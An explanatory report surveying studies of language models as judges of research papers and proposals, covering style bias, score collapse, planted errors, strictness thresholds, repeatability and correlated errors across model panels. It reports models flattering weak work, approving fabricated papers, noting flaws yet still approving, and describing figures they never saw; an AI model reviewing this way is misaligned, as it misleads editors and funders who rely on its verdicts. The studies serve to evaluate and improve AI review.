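The substance recognition rate is the share of comparisons in which the better version gets the higher score. The enriched version should score higher than the plain one, and the plain version should score higher than both the hollow and the flawed ones. This judge gets the first two comparisons right but gives the plain and flawed versions the same score. A tie counts as a failure, so its rate is 2/3.

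The adversarial win rate uses pairs in which the plain idea should beat a weaker but better-presented one. The plain idea loses 6 to 7 against the hollow idea with grand framing and wins 6 to 5 against the flawed, overconfident one, so the rate is 1/2.

A judge that gave everything a 6 would score 0 on all three measures, which is the best possible result for the style bias index and the worst possible for the other two.

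### Results for uncorrected judges

Ji and colleagues tested four general-purpose models and two specialised in reviewing. The table averages each general-purpose model's results over the three literature settings. It excludes results corrected with SciStyleExtractor, which Ji and colleagues also built.

| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition rate | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
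| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.979 | 0.143 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 | 0.457 | 0.567 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |

The overall averages on the last two measures look poor, since a judge that guessed and never gave a tie would average 0.5. But results varied so widely between judges that the averages don't describe any particular one. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, recognised the better version 80% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 14% of the time.

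Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger relative of the best performer, responded less to style but also recognised substance less often. Both results would be expected if it gave more ties. Llama-3.1-8B's result without literature needs a different explanation, because its scores moved a lot (its style bias index was 1.354), yet it put the better version ahead in only 2% of comparisons. It may often have preferred the worse version, but the three measures don't show whether it did.

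Giving the four models literature chosen for each idea, rather than none, cut their average style bias index from 0.73 to 0.32, but their average substance recognition rate also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. DeepSeek-V3.2's recognition rate fell the most, from 0.76 to 0.40. On the style bias index alone, the literature would seem to have improved the judges.

### When all the scores bunch together

The extreme case was OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained on scientific reviewing. On the fixed set of papers, its style bias index was 0.078, by far the lowest of the six judges. Its substance recognition rate and adversarial win rate were both exactly 0. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse, which means that a judge gives nearly the same score to everything.

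Training on reviews doesn't seem to be the whole cause. When given no literature, OpenReviewer had a style bias index of 0.494 and an adversarial win rate of 0.61. A long list of abstracts may have been too different from the single papers it had learned to review.

Models can also give similar scores to real papers of very different quality. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. When the models read only the text, their average scores for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2. Replacing the authors' affiliations with prestigious or obscure ones hardly changed the scores, but this is weak evidence that the models ignore prestige, because their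 scores also hardly changed with the quality of the paper.

### Weak points in the measures

The style bias index doesn't record whether a change in style raised or lowered the score. In the tomato example, the judge rewarded the grand narrative and penalised overconfidence, but both added 1 to the index. An average of 0.566 is therefore evidence that judges' scores differed between versions, not that judges favour grand ideas.

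Some of that difference may be noise. If a judge's repeated scores for the same text follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gap between two of them is

2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ.

In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's repeated scores for papers had a standard deviation of 0.49. A judge that noisy would have a style bias index of about 0.55 even if it had no style bias. The judges in SciStyleBench may have been less noisy, but the index doesn't subtract noise. Scoring the same paraphrase twice would show how much to subtract.

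The index also includes clarity, which presentation ought to affect. Ji and colleagues found the largest shifts in clarity, at 1.185 points, followed by feasibility at 0.702. If the overall average of 0.566 includes those figures, the other three criteria moved by an average of only about 0.31 points.

The substance recognition rate counts ties as failures, so a judge that often declares ties can score the same as one that guesses. For example, a judge that gets 50 comparisons right, 10 wrong and ties on 40 has a rate of 0.5, although it was right five times out of six when it chose a version. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would fix this. A preference for length could also inflate the rate, since an enriched idea will usually be longer than a plain one.

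The sample is smaller than 600 ideas suggests. The standard errors reported for the two rates equal *p*(1 − *p*)/100, which is the square of the standard error for 100 comparisons. For a rate of 0.5, the standard error should be 0.05, not 0.0025. Gaps as large as the one between Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are unlikely to be chance, but a five-point gap between two judges in one setting could easily be chance.

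For each of six styles, human checkers compared 40 rewritten versions with their sources. They found equal quality in 95% of the paraphrases, 87.5% of the grand narratives and 82.5% of the most hyped versions, which combine a grand narrative with claims of novelty and practical value. So in 7 of the 40 most hyped pairs, a judge had some reason to change its score. The published check doesn't cover the hollow, flawed and enriched versions. If DeepSeek-V3 sometimes wrote a "flawed" idea whose logic was fine, the measure counted it as an error when a judge correctly gave that idea the same score as the plain one.

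Three of the four general models are small, and the two specialised reviewers have only 8 billion parameters each. SciStyleBench therefore gives good reason to distrust a small open model until someone has tested it, but it provides little evidence about the strongest judges of 2026.

### Papers with most of the text missing

A cruder way to empty a paper is to delete most of it. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave three review systems running on GPT-4o an empty paper, then added text in stages. Two of the systems reported that the first version was empty, but the third, LLM Review, praised its "novel methodology" and good writing.

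| Average rating | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

On average, a paper with only a title scored at least as high as 42% of full papers. A judge that has to give a number to an unknown paper could reasonably guess the average rating, but it is a mistake to treat that guess as a review. A title contains no evidence of soundness, so a usable judge would refuse to score it or give it the lowest mark.

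The small difference between an introduction and a whole paper is more worrying, because the missing part contains the methods and results. Later tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to GPT-4o. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) gave a model different amounts of one paper, and its responses to the abstract and to the full text had essentially the same content. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) tested two models on comparative scoring and found that neither performed significantly differently with full papers than with titles and abstracts. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that health and life science articles generally score higher when the judge reads the full text, but notes that other research hasn't found those scores to be more accurate.

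An abstract contains a good deal of information about a paper's quality, so a judge could rank papers fairly well from abstracts alone, but it would miss any fault that appears only in the body.

### Papers with a break in the reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted this kind of fault. They treat an empirical paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main finding. A language model mapped this chain in 133 accepted AI papers and then broke one link at a time.

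In the oyster-shell paper, one type of edit would raise the number of diseased plants grown with shell from 12 to 28, close to the 31 diseased plants grown without it, but leave unchanged the conclusion that shell clearly helps. Another would add a conclusion about peppers, which were not in the experiment. A third would present a correlation as cause and effect, or remove a condition from the finding, such as "in greenhouses".

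This gave 391 papers with broken logic. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with neutral edits, such as changing American spelling to British or adding a few grammatical mistakes. They compared each version's review with the original paper's review by the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. If a reviewer had noticed the broken logic, its reviews should have changed more than they did for the neutral edits.

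None of the 12 reviewer set-ups showed a significant difference on any of the three. The set-ups included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two models trained on peer reviews. To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych simulated one by adding a comment about the planted fault to existing reviews and lowering their scores. The simulated reviewer's reactions to broken logic and to neutral edits differed by an average of 1.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the best of the 12 set-ups.

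A sample this size could miss an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the reviewers may have reacted slightly. The edits were also small, at two or three changes per paper, and some were debatable. Human annotators thought that 90% of a sample of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Human reviewers might also have missed many of the faults, but none read the broken papers in full.

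Neutral edits also changed the reviews. When a reviewer assessed a paper and its neutral version, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points across the two reviews appeared in both reviews, depending on the reviewer. Because reviews vary this much, a single before-and-after comparison can't show whether a judge noticed a flaw.

### How many errors newer models find

Checking whether a review mentions the planted error avoids some of this noise. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 papers and checked that the evidence against each one was still in the paper. The two older models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures. Neither found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received.

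The leading models of 2026 do much better. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from typos and wrong signs in equations to citations of papers that had concluded the opposite. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, the models found these shares:

| Judge | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
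|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 11.1% |

OpenReviewer, the model whose scores collapsed in SciStyleBench, found 1.1% and 1.7%. Much of the gap between the leading models came from how thoroughly they checked without being told to. A detailed prompt listing what to verify raised Gemini's shares to 37.3% and 51.1%.

A judge could find every planted error by objecting to every sentence, so Zubeldia and colleagues also had the models review clean copies. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and 12 were clearly wrong. This suggests that GPT-5.5 wasn't finding errors by objecting indiscriminately, although language models did most of the checking and a human checked the detection verdicts for only one paper.

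Faulty reasoning also seems easier to catch than it was in 2025. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them in a single reading and 71.6% with OpenAIReview, a program that has the model read one passage at a time and keep a running summary of definitions and claims. The program helped most with errors in prose, raising detection of faulty reasoning from 36.8% to 68.4%. The summary helps the model compare a conclusion with a result from ten pages earlier and notice if it doesn't follow.

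These tests don't refute Dycke and Gurevych's result, because they measure whether a model mentions an error instead of how it scores the paper, and they use different errors. A model can list a broken argument among fifteen other complaints and still give the paper the same score as before.

### Noticing a problem without lowering the score

Scores fall when a flaw is serious enough. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound proposals but only 1% after severe methodological flaws were added, though it still approved many weak proposals that already had subtler flaws. For finished papers, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview wrote about 22 comments on weaker papers and 16 on stronger ones. In random pairs of one weak and one strong paper, the weak one got more comments 83% of the time. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so GPT-5.5 may have recognised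 some of the famous ones.

Fabricated papers show how much a reviewer's comments and scores can disagree. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write papers on AI that reported results from experiments nobody had run. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them. Jiang and colleagues chose a threshold at which this panel would accept about the same share of real submissions as ICLR 2025 did, 31.7%. The panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the papers presented their results, so they did at least as well as real ones. With a slightly lower threshold, the highest rate was 82%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that this figure comes from AI reviewers and is not any conference's acceptance rate for such papers.

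Depending on the kind of fabrication, o3 questioned the integrity of 26% to 51% of the papers, but still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of those it had questioned. The other two reviewer models raised such concerns much less often.

An explicit instruction to look for fabrication didn't solve this. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, it raised the share with at least one warning from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues report only the total, so some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real papers. The warnings weren't very accurate either. With this instruction, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 did not correctly flag any of the fabricated ones.

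Even a judge that lowered its score when it raised a serious concern couldn't reliably detect a careful fabrication from the text, because an invented table can look exactly like a real one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of papers from automated research systems, about half of which had hidden methodological failures. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, which is close to guessing, and 81.5% of the time with the records of how the system had done the work.

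## Setting how strict the judge is

A judge that lists a serious flaw and approves the work anyway may just be too lenient. Telling it to be stricter helps if it rates sound work above weak work but approves too much of the weak work. If it can't tell them apart, it will reject more of both.

### Threshold and discrimination

A judge's threshold is the score an item needs for approval. The judge's discrimination is how well its scores separate good work from bad, whatever the threshold is. Suppose a judge gives ten sound proposals the scores 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and ten weak ones 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8.

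| Score needed for approval | Sound approved | Weak approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 6 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 8 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 9 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

Every row uses the same scores, so the judge's discrimination doesn't change. Across all 100 pairings of a sound proposal with a weak one, the sound one scores higher in 77, counting ties as half, compared with 50 for guessing. But the difference between the two approval rates rises from 20 points to 40 and then falls again as the threshold changes. A judge can therefore seem to improve when only its threshold has moved, and a threshold that is far too low can give the same difference as one that is far too high.

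### Proposals with the results removed

Ho, Liu and colleagues built *SoundnessBench* to test whether judges can reject badly designed research before anyone carries it out. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, whose reviewers had given soundness a separate score out of 4. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely. They classed papers averaging 3 or more as sound and those averaging 2 or less as weak, and dropped the rest. This left 641 sound papers and 458 weak ones.

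Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted a proposal from each paper, with the hypothesis and the planned experiments but no results. To catch made-up claims, other models split each proposal into individual claims and checked that the paper supported at least 70% of them. One of the weakest proposals would replace a standard component of neural networks with the absolute value function, |*x*|. All three of its experiments use the same small dataset of handwritten digits, and one measures success by visual inspection of the images.

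The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, so a paper may have been labeled weak for reasons that don't appear in its proposal. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal.

Twelve models wrote out their reasons and then classified each proposal as "high" or "low" in rigour. The standard prompt describes a low proposal as one with a vague or trivial hypothesis, missing controls, weak metrics or fundamental flaws. Under the strict prompt, the judge must answer "low" unless the plan clearly demonstrates rigour.

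| Judge | Standard: weak approved | Standard: sound approved | Difference | Strict: weak approved | Strict: sound approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 1.4 | 60.7% | 76.1% | 15.4 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | −1.6 | 49.7% | 47.0% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 17.8 | 23.6% | 60.4% | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 22.1 | 10.9% | 35.9% | 25.0 |
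| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25.4 | 27.8% | 66.4% | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 32.0 | 5.6% | 18.8% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 39.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 |

The first column gives the false-positive rate, which is how often a judge approves proposals that the reference standard rates as weak. The average is 74.0%, which Ho and colleagues describe as optimism bias.

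Imagine a pile of 100 sound proposals and 100 weak ones. With the standard prompt, an average judge approves 92 of the sound ones and 74 of the weak ones, so 55% of what it approves is sound, compared with 50% of the original pile. With the strict prompt it approves 36 and 20. The approved pile is now about 65% sound, but 64 sound proposals are gone. The difference between the approval rates has slipped from 17.8 points to 16.3. On average, then, strictness moved the threshold without improving discrimination. (As Li and colleagues found with their rewritten papers, it doesn't reliably protect against framing either.)

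### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4

The average combines large changes in both directions. GPT-5.4 had the largest difference under the standard prompt but rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict prompt, and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, approved only one. Without those two models, the average difference would have risen from 14.7 points to 19.6. Kimi Linear approved weak proposals slightly more often than sound ones under both prompts, so it had no useful ability to distinguish them that a change of threshold could bring out.

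Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be the success story, since its difference rose from 25.4 points to 38.6. But the invented example had a similar rise with no change in discrimination. To separate the two, one can assume that the judge has some underlying score for each proposal, and that these scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sound proposals and one for weak ones. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

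*d*′ = *z*(share of sound approved) − *z*(share of weak approved),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) ≈ 1. For Opus 4.6 under the standard prompt, *d*′ is 1.91 − 0.58 = 1.33. Under the strict prompt, it is 0.42 + 0.59 = 1.01. By this measure, Opus 4.6 became slightly worse at telling sound proposals from weak ones, and its results improved only because the threshold had moved to a better place.

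The assumption about the curves may be wrong, but the researchers' verdicts support the same conclusion. The difference for Opus 4.6, measured against those verdicts, was 35.4 points under the standard prompt and 35.6 under the strict one.

A better-placed threshold still helps someone who just wants fewer bad approvals. But the same strict wording put Opus 4.6 near a sensible threshold and made GPT-5.4 useless as a judge.

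### How the researchers did

The optimism didn't depend on which labels Ho and colleagues used. On the 327 proposals that the researchers judged, the false-positive rate with the standard prompt averaged 64.8% against the researchers' verdicts and 65.3% against the ICLR labels.

The percentages published in *SoundnessBench* can also be used to compare the researchers with GPT-5.4, though the paper doesn't do this. They imply that the researchers called 86 of the 327 proposals sound and agreed with the ICLR label on 260. If the ICLR labels are treated as correct, the researchers approved 58% of the sound proposals and 8% of the weak ones. GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt approved a similar 56% of the sound ones, but 27% of the weak ones.

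That comparison holds strictness towards sound work nearly constant, and GPT-5.4 still let through more than three times as many weak proposals. A low threshold therefore only partly explains the judges' problem. The evidence is limited because only one researcher judged each proposal, and a researcher may have recognised some of the papers. Ho and colleagues caution that these verdicts don't establish how well people can do at this task.

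### Possible explanations for the optimism

A judge might approve weak proposals because it lacks knowledge of the field. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a program that looks up earlier work on each proposed method and scores its soundness from 0 to 10. At a threshold of 6, it approved all 350 proposals. At a threshold of 8, it approved 73.3% of the sound ones and 66.0% of the weak ones. This is more balanced than either plain prompt, as they say, but the gap between the two approval rates is only 7 points, compared with 17 for the strict prompt on the same proposals. Looking up the literature made the judge's strictness more moderate but, if anything, made it worse at telling sound proposals from weak ones.

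Qwen3.5-35B was already lenient before instruction tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant and might make it too agreeable. The raw version approved 81.0% of the weak proposals, and the tuned version approved 80.8%.

Model size has a more mixed effect. Between the 2-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, approval of weak proposals rose from 69.0% to 80.8%, and Ho and colleagues conclude that larger models become more permissive. But approval of sound proposals rose more, from 71.8% to 92.8%. The gap grew from about 3 points to 12, so the larger model was also better at telling sound proposals from weak ones.

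The models may have read some of these papers, or their public reviews, during training. A judge that remembered the reviewers' verdicts should reject more of the weak proposals, so memory is more likely to hide the bias than cause it. Models whose training ended before papers were submitted to ICLR 2026 approved 77.5% of the weak proposals from that year, compared with 73.9% across all years. Hiding the names of methods changed approval rates by about one percentage point. But recognition can matter when a judge sees a paper's title. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that one version of Claude accepted every already-decided paper it said it recognised.

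Finally, Ho and colleagues checked whether superficial features could explain the pattern. A rule based only on a proposal's length approved 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the weak ones. It erred by rejecting too much sound work, so the judges evidently weren't just measuring length. Still, the 21.8-point gap between those approval rates is larger than the gap for seven of the 12 judges. The rule had an advantage, because its cut-off was based on the average lengths of these same sound and weak proposals, but a frontier model should be able to beat it anyway.

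### Flaws that consist of something missing

GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every proposal whose planted flaw was a dataset and metrics from the wrong field. The flaws in real weak proposals are often less visible because they are omissions. One proposal claimed its speech-processing method would need less computing power, but its plan didn't include measuring this. GPT-5.4 flagged the omission as important and still rated the proposal "high". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the missing measurements "may be implicitly covered".

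Omissions are hard to spot in finished papers too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions of information from the text. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the best system may have been better than the others at telling errors from sound text, or it may just have flagged more problems overall.

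Having to choose between "high" and "low" in *SoundnessBench* probably also makes judges look more optimistic. Another weak proposal described a language model that would need no task-specific training, although its training data included the tasks used to test it. GPT-5.4 listed several doubts about the fairness of the comparisons, then reasoned that, with only two options, the proposal was closer to "high" than to "low". A judge that takes "low" to mean fundamentally broken will approve mediocre work, and the wording of the standard prompt partly encourages that reading. But the researchers had the same two options and rejected most of the proposals.

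### Scores that are too high for nearly everything

Numerical scores can be lenient in the same way. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open models review papers from a collection of about 28,000, mostly in computer science. The models' average scores for full papers ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, while most human scores were between 3 and 7.

On papers that people had rated from 0 to 3, the models' scores were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average. On papers rated from 7 to 10, they were off by about 0.6 to 1.0. Akella and colleagues suspect that sycophancy keeps the models from giving low scores. They may be right, but a program that answered 8 every time would make similar errors, because 8 is much closer to the high ratings than to the low ones.

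The correlations are a better measure of how well the models distinguish better papers from worse ones. When five of the models scored papers from the title, keywords and abstract, the best rank correlation with human ratings was 0.15, and Llama 3.3 70B's was practically zero. Subtracting three points from every score would make the averages look right but leave the correlations unchanged. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because an abstract leaves out most of what the reviewers had read, but Akella and colleagues found no proportionate improvement when the models got the full text.

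*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reaches a similar result by comparing several ways of using a judge at ICLR's real acceptance rate. Only one matched the conference's decisions more often than rejecting every paper would, by 0.3 percentage points. Even after recalibration, the highest kappa was 0.112, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

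### Harsh verdicts on published articles

Judges can also be far too severe. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 published articles as if they were new submissions. The articles had appeared in 2026 in 20 general-science, life-science and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The most lenient model made one of those recommendations for 17.5% of the articles, and the harshest did for all of them.

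Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, chosen to suit its field. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Hamroun concludes that the models both reject good work and miss bad work.

The detection rates are the stronger part of that argument. Leading journals often ask for major revisions to papers they later publish, so a model that does the same isn't obviously wrong, although these were the final versions. The sample also had no rejected manuscripts, so we can't tell from the 75.6% whether the models would have been harsher on worse papers. Even without that comparison, an editor can learn nothing about an article from the verdict of the model that recommended major revision or rejection every time.

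### Why judges are lenient in one study and harsh in another

Some of the contrast comes from the choice of papers. A judge that recommends major revisions for everything will look harsh on 200 articles from *Nature* and similar journals, and lenient on 200 hopeless manuscripts. A study with only good papers can detect only excessive harshness. The headline figure from *SoundnessBench* covers only weak proposals, so it can detect only excessive leniency and needs to be reported with the approval rate for sound ones.

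The answers a judge can choose from also affect how strict it appears. SoundnessBench offers only "high" and "low", so a judge whose assessment is "good overall, but with several gaps" will often choose "high". On a journal's form, the same assessment fits "major revision". The "high" counts as lenient and the "major revision" as harsh, even if the two assessments are equally favourable. Finished articles also contain far more detail than a plan without results, so a model asked for criticism has more to criticise.

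Models also differ in how strict they are. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models judge the same papers on the same scale, and the average scores of the harshest and the most lenient differed by more than four points. A fixed rule, such as accepting papers that score 6 or more, would be severe with the harshest judge and would exclude almost no papers with the most lenient.

### Choosing a threshold

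Anyone who sets a threshold needs to know how often the judge accepts flawed work and how often it rejects sound work, both measured on work of known quality. Outside science, *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that language models checking the code for computer chips rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. A test containing only faulty designs would have hidden this. The biggest improvement in that study came from having the model give its reasons before its verdict. The judges in *SoundnessBench* already did that, so giving reasons first can't be enough for research proposals.

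A judge's strictness is easier to adjust if it gives numerical scores rather than verdicts. A user can try every cut-off for the scores on a labelled sample, but changing the verdicts means rewriting the prompt and hoping that the model doesn't react as GPT-5.4 did.

The best threshold also depends on what the errors cost. Going from the standard prompt to the strict one, the average judge in *SoundnessBench* turned away an extra 55.6% of the sound proposals and an extra 54.1% of the weak ones. If a share π of the proposals are sound, if carrying out a sound one is worth *b*, and if carrying out a weak one wastes *c*, the strict prompt is the better of the two when

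54.1 × (1 − π) × *c* > 55.6 × π × *b*.

If half the proposals are sound, a strict judge is worthwhile only when a wasted experiment costs at least slightly more than a good one is worth. If only one in ten is sound, a strict judge is worthwhile once a wasted experiment costs about a ninth of what a good one is worth. Strict judging may therefore suit an automated system that produces thousands of mostly poor ideas, but it probably doesn't suit a funder with a few dozen serious applications.

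A threshold also needs checking whenever the provider updates the model. If the new version scores every proposal a point lower, lowering the threshold by a point solves the problem, but if it ranks the proposals differently, no threshold will restore the old verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites work by Zhang and Yang that compared successive versions of several judges. In two of three series, most score changes of a point or more came with a change in the defects the judge named, which suggests that more than its strictness had changed.

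## Repeating a judgement and pooling several models

An item near the threshold may pass on one run and fail on the next. The obvious remedies are to average scores from several runs of the judge or from several models. How much either helps depends on where the errors come from.

A judge's score is roughly

score = quality + error shared by all models + this model's own error + random variation.

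Averaging repeated judgements from one model reduces only the random variation. Pooling different models also reduces their individual errors, because a model that scores too low can offset one that scores too high. Pooling does not remove a bias that all the models share. If every model adds two points for the sentence about global food security, the average of eight models is also two points too high.

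### How repeatable single scores are

In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

Those figures make the models look less consistent than they are, because requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test. If scores were equally likely to vary on every paper, a judge that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would give ten identical scores to only 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰). Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, though one point still matters when 5 means rejection and 6 means acceptance.

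Other studies also find that repeatability depends on the model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), two reviews of the same paper by the same language model differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.81 points. *PaperScorer* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's results were stable, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's had several percentage points of noise unless averaged over multiple runs.

A judge can also be repeatable because it hardly uses its scale. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, twenty models reviewed ICLR 2027 submissions on a scale from 1 to 4, and 473 of their 475 ratings were a 2 or a 3. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. Such a judge will nearly always give a paper the same rating again, but its ratings contain almost no information.

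On a small set of papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol distinguished accepted from rejected papers better when asked for a percentile, meaning the paper's estimated rank among all submissions, than when asked for a rating. Its ratings put an accepted paper above a rejected one 49% of the time, counting ties as half, while its percentiles did so 66% of the time.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, reports a similar case. Over four runs, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade each time to 86.5% of submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%. On one of the stricter pass-or-fail decisions, GPT-6 Astra was 100% consistent, but it had failed every submission.

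### What repetition leaves in place

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* measured both the noise and what remained after averaging. GPT-4o-mini scored the abstracts of 11,513 ICLR submissions three times. The reliability of a single score was 0.417, which means that about 42% of the variation in scores came from differences between papers, and the rest from differences between runs. If the random errors are independent, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of

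*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*),

where *R* is the reliability of one run. This gives 0.68 for three runs and 0.78 for five, a large improvement. But agreement with the conference's accept-or-reject line barely moved. Kappa stayed between 0.046 and 0.052, close to chance, for up to five runs. The model scored nearly every paper above the threshold, and it did so every time.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compared an elaborate reviewing program with a one-paragraph prompt on the same model. The program's scores varied only a quarter as much between runs, but it was hardly any better at separating accepted from rejected papers.

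Repeating a judgement with the same model also doesn't show how much the verdict depends on the choice of model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, running Claude Opus 4.6 again moved one paper across the acceptance line, while replacing it with Opus 5.5 moved 15 of 22 papers, all from acceptance to rejection.

### The effective number of judges

The gain from pooling depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the error of the average of *n* judges has variance

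σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For eight judges with an error correlation of 0.3, this is 8/3.1, or about 2.6.

| Judges in the panel | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
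| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/*r*, however many are added. The formula also somewhat overstates the benefit of pooling, because a correlation is unaffected by any error that is the same for every paper. Eight judges that score papers two points too high on average could have a correlation of 0, and their pooled scores would still average two points too high.

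*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this kind of measure to panels of language-model judges in general. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. Weighting some judges more than others didn't help either.

### Eight models on 1,404 papers

The most thorough test on scientific papers is *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026), which used panels of up to eight models to review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The models came from eight families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

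A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best among the models. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. If the models' errors had been independent, the eight should have done about as well as eight human reviewers.

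The 2.6 in the table falls within that range, but it only illustrates the effect and isn't the study's measure. Wei and colleagues compared the panel with groups of human reviewers, whose errors are also somewhat correlated, while the formula gives an equivalent number of hypothetical judges whose errors are uncorrelated. The correlation of 0.3 is also an assumption.

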